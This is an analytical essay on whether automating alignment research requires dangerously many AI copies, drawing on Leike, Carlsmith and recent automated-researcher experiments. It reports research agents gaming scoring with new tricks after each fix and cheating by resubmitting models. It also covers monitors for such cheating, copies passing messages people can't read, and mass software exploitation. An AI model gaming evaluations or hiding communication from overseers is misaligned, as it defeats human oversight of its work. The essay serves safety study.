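# Does automating alignment research require a dangerous number of AI copies?

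## The plan to automate alignment research and the objection from scale

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment refers to a system's aims, not its skill or morals. An aligned system could still be too weak to succeed, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) explains, and it could faithfully help a criminal run a scam. Some alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, such as testing whether a new training method makes a language model deceive its users less often. Some consists of arguments that nobody can yet test, such as those about how a system far more intelligent than people would behave.

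Several AI companies expect to hand much of alignment research to very large numbers of copies of AI models. Critics object that running so many copies is itself dangerous, so the plan would require the deployment that the research is meant to make safe. Whether they are right depends on how the number of copies the research needs compares with the number that could cause serious harm.

A trained model is a large file of numbers, its weights. Producing the file is much slower and more expensive than running it. The developer loads the same file onto as many sets of chips as it owns or rents, and each running process is a copy, or instance, with its own instructions and task. Adding a copy takes chip time and electricity, rather than the years of education and long search needed to add a human researcher. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, presented this as the attraction of the plan in an interview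 with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, saying that to get more AI, "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the processors on which models run. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* builds a much more dangerous scenario on the same fact, in which a company trains one model and then sets many copies of it to automate science and technology together.

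### From Leike's proposal to the alignment MVP

The plan took shape in March 2022, when Leike used his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, to propose a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a business term for a first version just good enough to be useful. People would build one system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its successors, instead of trying to solve alignment for every future system themselves. Leike thought this was feasible partly because judging an idea is often easier than having it, and partly because the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them. Automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment progress. He also wondered what the best of a million machine-generated alignment ideas would look like, so the proposal involved large numbers from the start.

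OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a programme to carry out the proposal. A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would have four years and 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its goal was to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its efforts. Leike told Filan that such researchers might do thousands of years' worth of work every week, which he saw as a good way to keep up if AI capabilities began to rise very fast. He conceded that people could never give detailed feedback on the output of millions of virtual workers.

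The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told reporters that it had disbanded the team and would spread its work across other groups, according to Quartz. Later that month, Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, would lead a new safety committee. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, a rival company that has since published work on automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automation might go wrong, but still calls it "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence.

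Joe Carlsmith, a researcher now at Anthropic, set a more demanding target than Leike, whose original alignment MVP only had to help with the research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP as AI that safely does every cognitive task of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He aims at this milestone rather than directly at aligned superintelligence because an aligned superintelligence would itself be an alignment MVP, so the MVP cannot be harder to build and may be much easier. Once it is reached, people might still supervise the research and step in when they see a problem.

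The definition doesn't specify the number of copies. A developer might have good evidence that one copy of a model does alignment research safely, but much weaker evidence that ten thousand copies would.

### The objection

Apart from scale, an older and more familiar worry is that the plan is circular, because developers need some solution to alignment before they can trust an AI researcher, and they want the AI researcher in order to find that solution. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay that responds to Leike's interview, answers this with bootstrapping, in which developers align a weak system with existing methods, use it to help align a somewhat stronger one, and repeat. This works only if the AI researcher is easier to align than a superintelligence. The essay suggests that one way to keep it easier to align is to hold the system at human level and run many copies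 of it.

A reader objected to this step in the comments. People might safely run one human-level AI researcher at human speed without understanding how its mind works, the commenter wrote, but a great many of them running at many times human speed would form a system with dynamics that don't matter in a single one. The essay's author replied that extra copies increase the amount of work done but not its quality, and that GPT-4 was more capable and more dangerous than ten copies of GPT-3. Another comment gave an example where more work is enough to do harm. One human-level system might find a serious unknown flaw in widely used software every couple of months, while thousands of faster ones could find thousands of flaws and break into almost anything.

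The reply about GPT-3 is sound for ten copies of a weak model but less reassuring for very large numbers of capable ones. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* considers software emulations of people who are clever and work well in teams. It argues that billions of them running at a hundred times human speed would probably soon surpass humanity in science, economics and war, though none would be smarter than the original person. It adds that a collective of decent people would probably not kill everyone, so even a group that powerful need not be dangerous. Research deployments of thousands of copies fall somewhere between these two cases, and neither case settles what would happen at that scale.

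Put as an argument, the objection from scale runs as follows:

1. Enough alignment research, done in time, takes far more labour than people can supply.
2. That labour has to come from very many fast copies of an AI model.
3. At that number, safety arguments about one copy no longer suffice.
4. So the deployment large enough to be useful is also the dangerous one.

The first premise rests on a race between two feedback loops that Carlsmith describes. In one, AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI, and in the other they speed up the work of making such AI safe. If the first loop runs on machine labour while the second depends on people, who are slow and few, safety falls behind. Transformer's figures imply that roughly 600 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk in 2025. Carlsmith also lists ways the premise could fail. Alignment could turn out to be easy, dangerous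 AI could be a long way off, or governments and companies could agree on a long pause. He thinks it unwise to count on any of these. That seems right, but it makes the premise a judgement about what to prepare for rather than an established fact.

Even if the second premise is right and machines must supply the labour, a modest number of copies might be enough if they are very fast or very capable.

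The third premise does not establish that a large group of copies is dangerous. It establishes only that a single-system safety argument, one built on observations of one copy or one run at a time, does not cover the group. A thousand copies could be safe even if nobody can show it. To complete the argument, a critic must add either a factual claim or a rule. The factual claim is that large groups of copies create a collective danger, a risk of serious harm that no single copy would pose. Evidence for this claim would have to come from groups of agents, observed or modelled as groups. The rule is that developers must not run what they cannot show to be safe. This rule is defensible, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the large deployment is unjustified.

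### What "requires" can mean

The claim that automated alignment research *requires* a dangerous number of copies might be about the research problem, competition between developers, or how developers behave.

Read as a claim about the problem, the objection means that no smaller deployment could ever do the work, however long it ran, which is hard to believe. A hundred copies running for ten years supply as many agent-hours (copies multiplied by the hours each runs) as a thousand copies running for one. If human experts could solve alignment given enough decades, a handful of copies at least as good as those experts should be able to solve it too. The claim holds only if some discoveries need many minds working at once, or if even unlimited expert-level research would fail, in which case adding copies would not help either.

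The claim about competition is that no smaller deployment could finish before rivals build dangerous AI. This is far more plausible, and it is part of the first premise because of the words "in time". It also makes the answer depend on the developer's lead, which is the time it has before rivals reach its present level of capability. A deployment too small for a lead of six months might be large enough for a lead of five years, so an agreement among rivals to slow down could make the claim false without any scientific advance. This is one reason Carlsmith regards restraint in building more capable AI as extremely important even if automation succeeds.

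Finally, the claim may be a prediction that developers will choose the large deployment even if a smaller one would do, because copies are cheap and the pressure to hurry is strong. A point Leike made to Filan counts against this. A commercial chatbot that gives up performance for safety loses customers, but an automated alignment researcher only has to be useful to its developer, who can tolerate a lot of inefficiency. Leike was talking about training the system on small, separately judged tasks, but the same reasoning applies to running fewer copies. It applies less well if the developer believes a competitor is three months behind, because working more slowly could cause it to lose its lead.

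Evidence can bear on one of these claims without bearing on the others. For example, a demonstration that fifty copies could do the work in ten years would refute the claim about the research problem, but a developer with a two-year lead would learn almost nothing from it.

### The useful number and the dangerous number

Suppose a developer has chosen a model, its running speed, what the copies may do and how they may communicate. The *useful number* is the smallest number of copies, running at the same time, that completes enough alignment research within the developer's lead. The *dangerous number* is the smallest number at which the risk of serious harm from the copies together exceeds what the people responsible will accept. A safe window exists only if the useful number is lower than the dangerous number. The objection from scale concludes, in effect, that no safe window exists.

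Bowkis and colleagues argue that research agents with no hostile intent could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, which leads people to deploy a misaligned system. Serious harm therefore need not involve an attack or an escape.

A simple formula shows how the useful number behaves. Let *W* be the missing research in researcher-years, *s* the speed of a copy relative to a person who does work of the same quality, and *T* the lead in years. If the work divides perfectly among the copies, then

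useful number = *W* / (*s* × *T*).

If *W* is what 600 researchers would do in ten years, or 6,000 researcher-years, a developer with a one-year lead needs 6,000 copies working at human speed. At ten times human speed it needs 600, or 120 if its lead is also five years. Leike describes a much larger effort, a thousand years of work per week, which takes 52,000 copies at human speed or 520 at a hundred times human speed. These figures are arithmetic on invented inputs. Nobody knows *W*, and research does not divide perfectly among copies, so any given *W* would take more of them than this arithmetic gives.

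The formula obscures the role of capability. No number of copies is enough if the model is too weak to do the hard parts of the research, and even one copy is dangerous if it can overpower its developer's safeguards alone. In *AI for AI safety*, an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" between these extremes, where AI systems can radically improve safety but can't disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. He doubts that developers can count on reaching it or staying there for long. His sweet spot is a range of capability, while the safe window is a range of numbers of copies at a given capability, but developers may likewise fail to reach the safe window or stay within it.

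If copies work faster, fewer are needed to do useful research, but this may not widen the window between the useful number and the dangerous number. If harm also depends on the total amount of work per hour, as in the example of the software flaws, then doubling the speed halves both numbers and the ratio between them does not change. Speed also leaves human overseers less time to notice trouble, although a few fast copies have fewer channels between them to monitor.

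Restricting the copies' permissions looks more promising. Leike argued in 2022 that a system could be very helpful for alignment research without access to the open internet. Where that is true, cutting off access raises the number of copies it would take to be dangerous and does little to hinder the research. Preventing the copies from running experiments on other models would probably also make them safer, but it would slow down much of their research.

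Coupling is the degree to which copies can communicate, share files or affect one another's work. Copies that share their results avoid repeating one another's failed experiments, so the developer needs fewer of them. But shared files can also spread an error or a plan from one copy to all the rest, in which case fewer copies are enough to cause serious harm. Which effect is larger depends on the task and on what the copies exchange.

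Whether ten thousand copies are too many depends on the model, its speed, its permissions, its links and the safeguards around it. Better safeguards can make it safe enough to use a number of copies that was previously too dangerous, and Carlsmith expects AI labour to help build those safeguards.

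## Why the plans call for thousands of fast copies

Plans for automated research call for many copies because they assume that a great deal of alignment research still needs to be done and that time is short. Hardware also shapes the plans, because a company that can train a highly capable model already has enough chips to run a huge number of copies. The copies will therefore be available whether or not the research needs them.

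### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes a capabilities feedback loop, which speeds up the development of more capable AI, and a safety feedback loop, which speeds up the work of making it safe. He is most scared of scenarios in which the capabilities loop accelerates sharply while people still limit the pace of safety work. Automating alignment research would let safety work accelerate for the same reason and at about the same time.

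Evidence that the capabilities loop is running grew much stronger in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports METR's view that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that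 it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

A doubling falls far short of the scenarios Carlsmith fears, but it already matters for the first premise. If 600 human researchers would have had ten years before a dangerous capability arrived, a doubled pace gives them five, so they can supply 3,000 researcher-years instead of 6,000. It is much less certain whether the pace will keep rising. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. A developer who waits for proof of an explosion may therefore get it too late to act, which is a reason to prepare but not evidence that one is coming.

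Outsiders know much less about the safety loop. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and they propose metrics to find out. Anthropic estimates that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development (R&D), and about 12% of the portion that went to AI-driven R&D, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

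Leike gave Filan a reason to expect the safety loop to do well. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so if automation benefits both equally, alignment gains more in proportion. This is right if "equally" means the same amount of labour. Suppose 600 people work on alignment and 6,000 on capabilities, and each group receives copies that do the work of another 6,000. Alignment then has eleven times as much labour as before, while capabilities research has only twice as much. But companies don't have to divide their copies equally, and alignment gains more in proportion only if its share of the machine labour is larger than its share of the human labour. With these invented staffing numbers, the threshold is about 9%, which lies between Anthropic's two figures.

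Leike also told Filan that ordinary machine learning research and alignment research would not become automated at the same rate without deliberate effort. He expected the field to get very good at automating the design and running of machine learning experiments, since everyone in it wants that. Deciding which experiments would improve human oversight of AI, or which line of alignment research to pursue, is a different set of tasks, and he saw automating them as his team's job. If he is right, a developer that just waits for better models will have automated capabilities researchers before it has automated alignment researchers of the same quality.

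### A thousand years a week

Leike made his remark about thousands of years of work every week when asked how fast AI might improve. He thought a fast takeoff, a sudden and rapid rise in AI capabilities, was reasonably likely. He compared it to game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which improved a lot from one week to the next. He was responding to an extreme scenario, not estimating how much alignment research remains, so someone who expects slower progress has no reason to adopt his figure as a target.

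*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* works out what the figure would demand, using Amdahl's law, a standard formula for how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. If machines do a fraction *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p*).

Automating 90% of the work makes it 10 times faster, and automating 99% makes it 100 times faster. Doing a thousand years of work in a week means working 52,000 times faster, which requires automating about 99.998% of the work.

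That calculation is for one person. The requirement is less extreme if a team shares the remaining human work. Leike spoke of automating 99% or 99.9% of tasks. At 99.9%, each person's output rises a thousandfold, so 52 people could sustain a thousand years of work a week. At 99%, it would take 520 people.

According to the essay, the 99% case is more realistic. In its example, the AI writes complete papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and a human researcher spends an hour reading and evaluating each one. Sustaining Leike's pace would then take 520 people who did nothing but read, almost as many as the roughly 600 who worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk in 2025. Each reader could keep up with 100 copies working at human speed, or ten copies working ten times faster, and any additional copies would produce papers that nobody reads.

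Something similar is already happening with software. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic has found that human code review is its new bottleneck. So whether or not the copies are dangerous, a developer that wants the full benefit of very many of them must either find hundreds of capable reviewers or have people check a much smaller share of the output.

### How many copies the training chips can run

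Once training ends, the chips that trained a model are available to run copies of it, and a short derivation gives the number of copies.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let *P* be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), *D* the number of tokens in the training data, and *T* the length of the training run in seconds. By the usual approximations, training takes about 6*PD* arithmetic operations, while writing one token takes about 2*P*. Chips that finish the training in *T* seconds perform 6*PD*/*T* operations per second. If they run the model just as efficiently, they can write

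tokens per second = (6*PD*/*T*) / 2*P* = 3*D*/*T*.

A bigger model takes more computation to run, but its developer also needed more chips to train it, so the model's size cancels out when estimating how many copies those chips can run. A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computation is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so bigger models are also trained on more data, which requires still more chips. Developers of the models that take the most computation to train therefore have the chips to run the most copies.

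A calculation from 2023 applies this to alignment research. It imagines a developer that trains a model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips then in the world. Those chips could train a model with about 11 trillion parameters, and afterwards they could write a little over 20 million tokens per second with it. The calculation uses 23 million and goes on as follows:

1. Each copy writes 50 tokens per second, so the chips can run 460,000 copies.
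2. It takes 100 tokens to replace one second of a human researcher's work, written as ten parallel streams of ten tokens each. Ten copies working together therefore do the job of one researcher.
3. Ten tokens take a copy a fifth of a second, so this artificial researcher works five times as fast as a person.
4. People work about a third of the hours in a week and chips can work all of them, which raises the ratio to 15.

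By this calculation, every month of lead provides the work of 15,000 researchers for 15 months. On its own assumptions, the number of researchers should be about three times higher. Each artificial researcher uses 500 tokens per second (ten copies at 50 each), and 23 million divided by 500 is 46,000. The error appears to come from the last step, which divides the total work by 15. The calculation includes the advantage of working around the clock in each researcher's speed but not in the total work, so the total is too small.

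With the correction, one month of lead provides 57,500 researcher-years of work. The hypothetical backlog of 6,000 researcher-years from the previous section would take about three days if the work divided perfectly among the copies. A larger training run, with a thousand times the computation and finished in four months instead of twelve, would let the developer run almost a hundred times as many copies.

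These results depend on the exchange rate between tokens and human work, and the figure of 100 tokens is one that its author admits to having more or less made up. A single rate is also too simple, because AI systems have different strengths from people and may need few tokens for some tasks and enormous numbers for others. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which can raise the number of tokens per unit of useful work. The calculation also leaves no chips for experiments. Carlsmith observes that alignment experiments often need much less computation than capabilities experiments, but adds that this could change quickly if researchers had to try out different versions of the initial stage of training, which uses the most computation.

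Much research consists of steps that must be done in order, because the result of one experiment determines what to try next. So if copies worked at human speed, a one-month lead would leave time for only one month of such steps, however many copies the developer ran. At 15 times human speed, it would leave time for 15 months of them. Faster copies save time on thinking and writing code but not on waiting for large training runs, which Leike told Filan usually take a few months.

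He drew some comfort from this delay. Even if an AI system finds out how to build a much more capable successor, the developer must still train it, and can use the existing system for alignment research in the meantime. The length of the delay is therefore one natural estimate of how much time a developer that refuses to slow down has for this research.

### What developers run now

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint. That deployment is already large enough to concern a critic who worries about thousands of copies.

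Most of these agents are probably not automated alignment researchers in the sense the plans require. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured reached full autonomy, in which Claude would also find the problem and deploy the solution without human involvement. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages.

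If the agents divide between safety and other work in the same proportion as the computing power for AI-driven R&D, about 3,600 of them work on safety. This is a rough guess, since it combines an August count of agents with a July measurement of computing power.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a more independent system, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028, and that such a researcher could also do safety or alignment work. The company believes it has already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The 2028 target doesn't include a number of copies.

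By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. With eight-hour workdays, that is about 25 agent-hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Agents' total hours had first exceeded people's only in June. Running time overstates the agents' contribution, because over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

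Developers adopted large numbers of agents for ordinary research before any developer had an automated researcher good enough for Carlsmith's alignment MVP. If they stopped trying to automate alignment research, most of the copies would probably keep running.

### Needed, or merely available?

The 2023 calculation lets us compare supply with need. A developer with a one-year lead and the same backlog of 6,000 researcher-years would need 400 artificial researchers, working at 15 times human speed, to finish in time. The number of copies depends on how many it takes to match one human researcher. The table assumes that every artificial researcher works at the same speed, so less efficient models need more copies running in parallel to reach it.

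| Tokens to replace one second of a researcher's work | Artificial researchers the chips can run | Copies needed to finish in a year | Share of the 460,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46,000 | 4,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4,600 | 40,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 460 | 400,000 | 87% |

The developer needs thousands of copies in the top row, which would take about 1% of its capacity, and nearly all of its capacity in the bottom row. With a lead of three months instead of a year, it would need four times as many copies, which makes the bottom row impossible and raises the top row to 16,000. The second premise is that the labour must come from very many copies, and on these inputs even the most efficient model needs thousands. Whether it needs hundreds of thousands depends on a number that its author made up. A smaller backlog would reduce every entry in the same proportion, while duplicated effort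 among the copies would raise them.

Some parts of alignment research could make good use of many copies. Carlsmith imagines huge suites of automated tests of how a model behaves in a very wide range of situations. Thousands of copies can run such tests with little communication. He also suggests having large teams of AIs spend a long time evaluating difficult pieces of work, then training other AIs to imitate the team's judgements. In that case, most of the copies would be checking research instead of producing it.

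Using many weak copies may even be safer than using one brilliant model whose reasoning nobody understands. A developer can run so many copies that together they could outproduce human researchers, even if each copy were much less capable than a person. They would make progress by thinking for a long time, splitting problems into small pieces and generating many possible answers. People could follow most of the individual steps, since a weak model rarely makes a leap that a person couldn't have made.

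The argument is good as far as the individual steps go, but it is weaker if developers train the whole group together for results, because the copies might then learn to exchange messages that people can't read. It also depends on numbers making up for a lack of ability, which may not happen on the hardest problems. Developers have since found that letting one copy reason for longer can improve its work, so future research may rely less on large numbers of weak copies than the argument implies.

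Other evidence suggests that developers will use whatever capacity they have, regardless of need. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that computing power subject to new controls will naturally be put to other uses. These were training workloads, not research agents, but an idle chip costs a developer the same in either case.

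However, the copies are not especially cheap. OpenAI's median researcher now uses more than $600 of agent time per day at the prices outside customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs may be lower, but at these prices a developer has reason to ask whether another thousand copies would add anything. That depends on how quickly the benefit of each added copy declines. A developer that could slow down its other work would also need fewer copies.

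A company that already runs tens of thousands of agents could move some of them from capabilities research to alignment research without starting any new copies. This would slow capabilities research a little and speed up alignment research. If tens of thousands of agents are dangerous together, they were already dangerous before the move. The objection to scale would then apply to the company's whole research deployment, of which alignment research is a small part.

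## What small teams of research agents have achieved

Developers already run tens of thousands of agents, but the most direct evidence that agents can do alignment research comes from teams of five to twelve. These teams did very well on problems that a computer could score. Agents that worked on open questions did the engineering without help but produced poor research.

A research problem is outcome-gradable if an automatic test can score proposed solutions. Making a model refuse more harmful requests is outcome-gradable, provided somebody has built a good test for it, but deciding which failures would matter most in a far more capable successor is not. Agents can try hundreds of ideas on an outcome-gradable problem and keep whichever scores best, so people don't have to read about the rest.

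### Weak models teaching strong ones

Anthropic announced the first of these experiments in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and some of their feedback will be wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem in which a weak model stands in for the people. The weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers want the stronger model to end up better than the weak model.

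They measure this with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the student gets 80% after learning from correct labels but 65% after learning from the teacher. The PGR is then 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

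The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. The student model had 4 billion parameters and the teacher model had half a billion. Models this small take less than two hours to train, so the agents could try many ideas.

To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each copy ran experiments in its own isolated environment, sent predictions to a remote server for scoring, and shared findings and code with the others. The researchers gave each copy a different, vague starting direction and let it decide what to do next. The nine copies used 800 agent-hours in total, cost about $18,000 and reached a PGR of 0.97.

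Some of the agents' ideas were simple. In one, the student first learns from the half of the examples that the teacher labelled most confidently, and then from all of them in smaller steps. This method alone reached 0.68, almost three times the human score.

The agents had several advantages over the two human researchers. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time. They tuned existing methods, while the agents received working code for those methods and could also invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap between the researchers' score of 0.23 and the agents' 0.97, but they make tests on new data more informative than the headline score.

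Those tests gave mixed results. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 when the researchers applied it to checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate on code.

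The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of extracting the model's own preferences, which the method needs, was too crude. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had a PGR of 0.78, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at that scale. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

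The agents also gamed the scoring. On maths, for example, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student ignore the teacher and choose that answer. The researchers disqualified entries like this, but they had predicted none of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Even with nine copies, people had to inspect the methods as well as the results.

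### Repairing ten known failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten failures that people already find in language models. Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five automated researchers, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it for up to 48 hours, repeating the following steps:

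1. An agent proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects it if it breaks the rules or doesn't match the paper. The rules forbid copying behaviour from the agent itself or from any other frontier model.
3. The agent uses the method to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip.
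4. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can read it.

The program measured each failure with three to five tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three tests gives a score of 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. If a method fails to improve the result on just one test, its overall score is zero. The program also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

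An earlier version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows how much of the gap the best method closed for each failure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Asserts a falsehood under pressure despite having the right information | 82% |
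| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
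| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The later version drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. It also adds "largely" to the claim that the methods preserve general capability. The new wording fits the results better. The agents made progress on every failure, but they closed only about a quarter of the sycophancy gap, and they could work only on failures that people already knew how to measure.

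The improvements carried over to new conditions better than those in the weak-to-strong experiment. Chen and colleagues withheld one further test for each failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these tests. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although the largest had only about 14 billion parameters. In almost every case, they also persisted under Petri, an automated tool for provoking bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Using several tests for each failure seems to have been important, because agents that optimised for only one found methods that didn't generalise.

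The project also provides tentative evidence of how much sharing results between copies matters. When the researchers stopped the five agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. When the researchers removed the literature survey instead, the share fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two starting points (23.3% and 29.4%) differ by about as much as sharing results appeared to help, so that benefit could be mostly chance.

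### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on at least one of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

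The comparison is uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from the scores. Taking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is. Feedback seems especially valuable for avoiding side effects. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general capability and scored above zero. People who could run that check might have fixed their ideas.

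The agents' lead over people was much smaller for the best ideas than for the average ones. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. But the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. A team of people who could test and revise their ideas might well have caught up, although probably not at the same price. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, plus the chips for training. The researchers paid the people $150 an hour.

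Thirty runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well, on average, as thirty in which they chose their own direction. However, agents in both groups had read the same survey of published research, so the comparison doesn't show that they can do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used a single published technique. The agents mostly contributed by repeatedly improving things that people had already discovered.

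The agents appeared to cheat less than in the earlier experiment. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and none of those attempts produced a reported method. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

The true rate of cheating may be higher than Chen and colleagues found. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) tested whether AI monitors could search 169 long records and find the exact commands that research agents had used to cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false alarms. Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong in a record, so this score doesn't show how many cheats Chen and colleagues missed.

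### Training a stronger model

In the experiments so far, the agents were much more capable than the models they trained, whereas bootstrapping needs a weaker model to help align a stronger one. Correcting one failure can also make another worse.

Chen and colleagues addressed the second difficulty with two teams of twelve agents. Each team spent a week on a larger open model, one with 32 billion parameters and the other with 72 billion. Both teams reduced all ten failures at once, each using up to about 2,000 agent-hours.

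For the first difficulty, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The early version had received some alignment-related training but lacked most of the training Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

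The seven-point difference means that Sonnet 5 left a quarter more of the gap open than Anthropic's full training did (35% versus 28%). Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the model's score on Petri, the same tool used to measure the final result. Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison favors the agent, because the production procedure also has to address failures beyond the ten in the experiment, such as political bias.

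Nobody tested whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. The two models were also very close in capability. So the experiment is good evidence that a slightly weaker model can correct known faults in a stronger one with few resources, but much weaker evidence about a successor that is far more capable.

### Open questions

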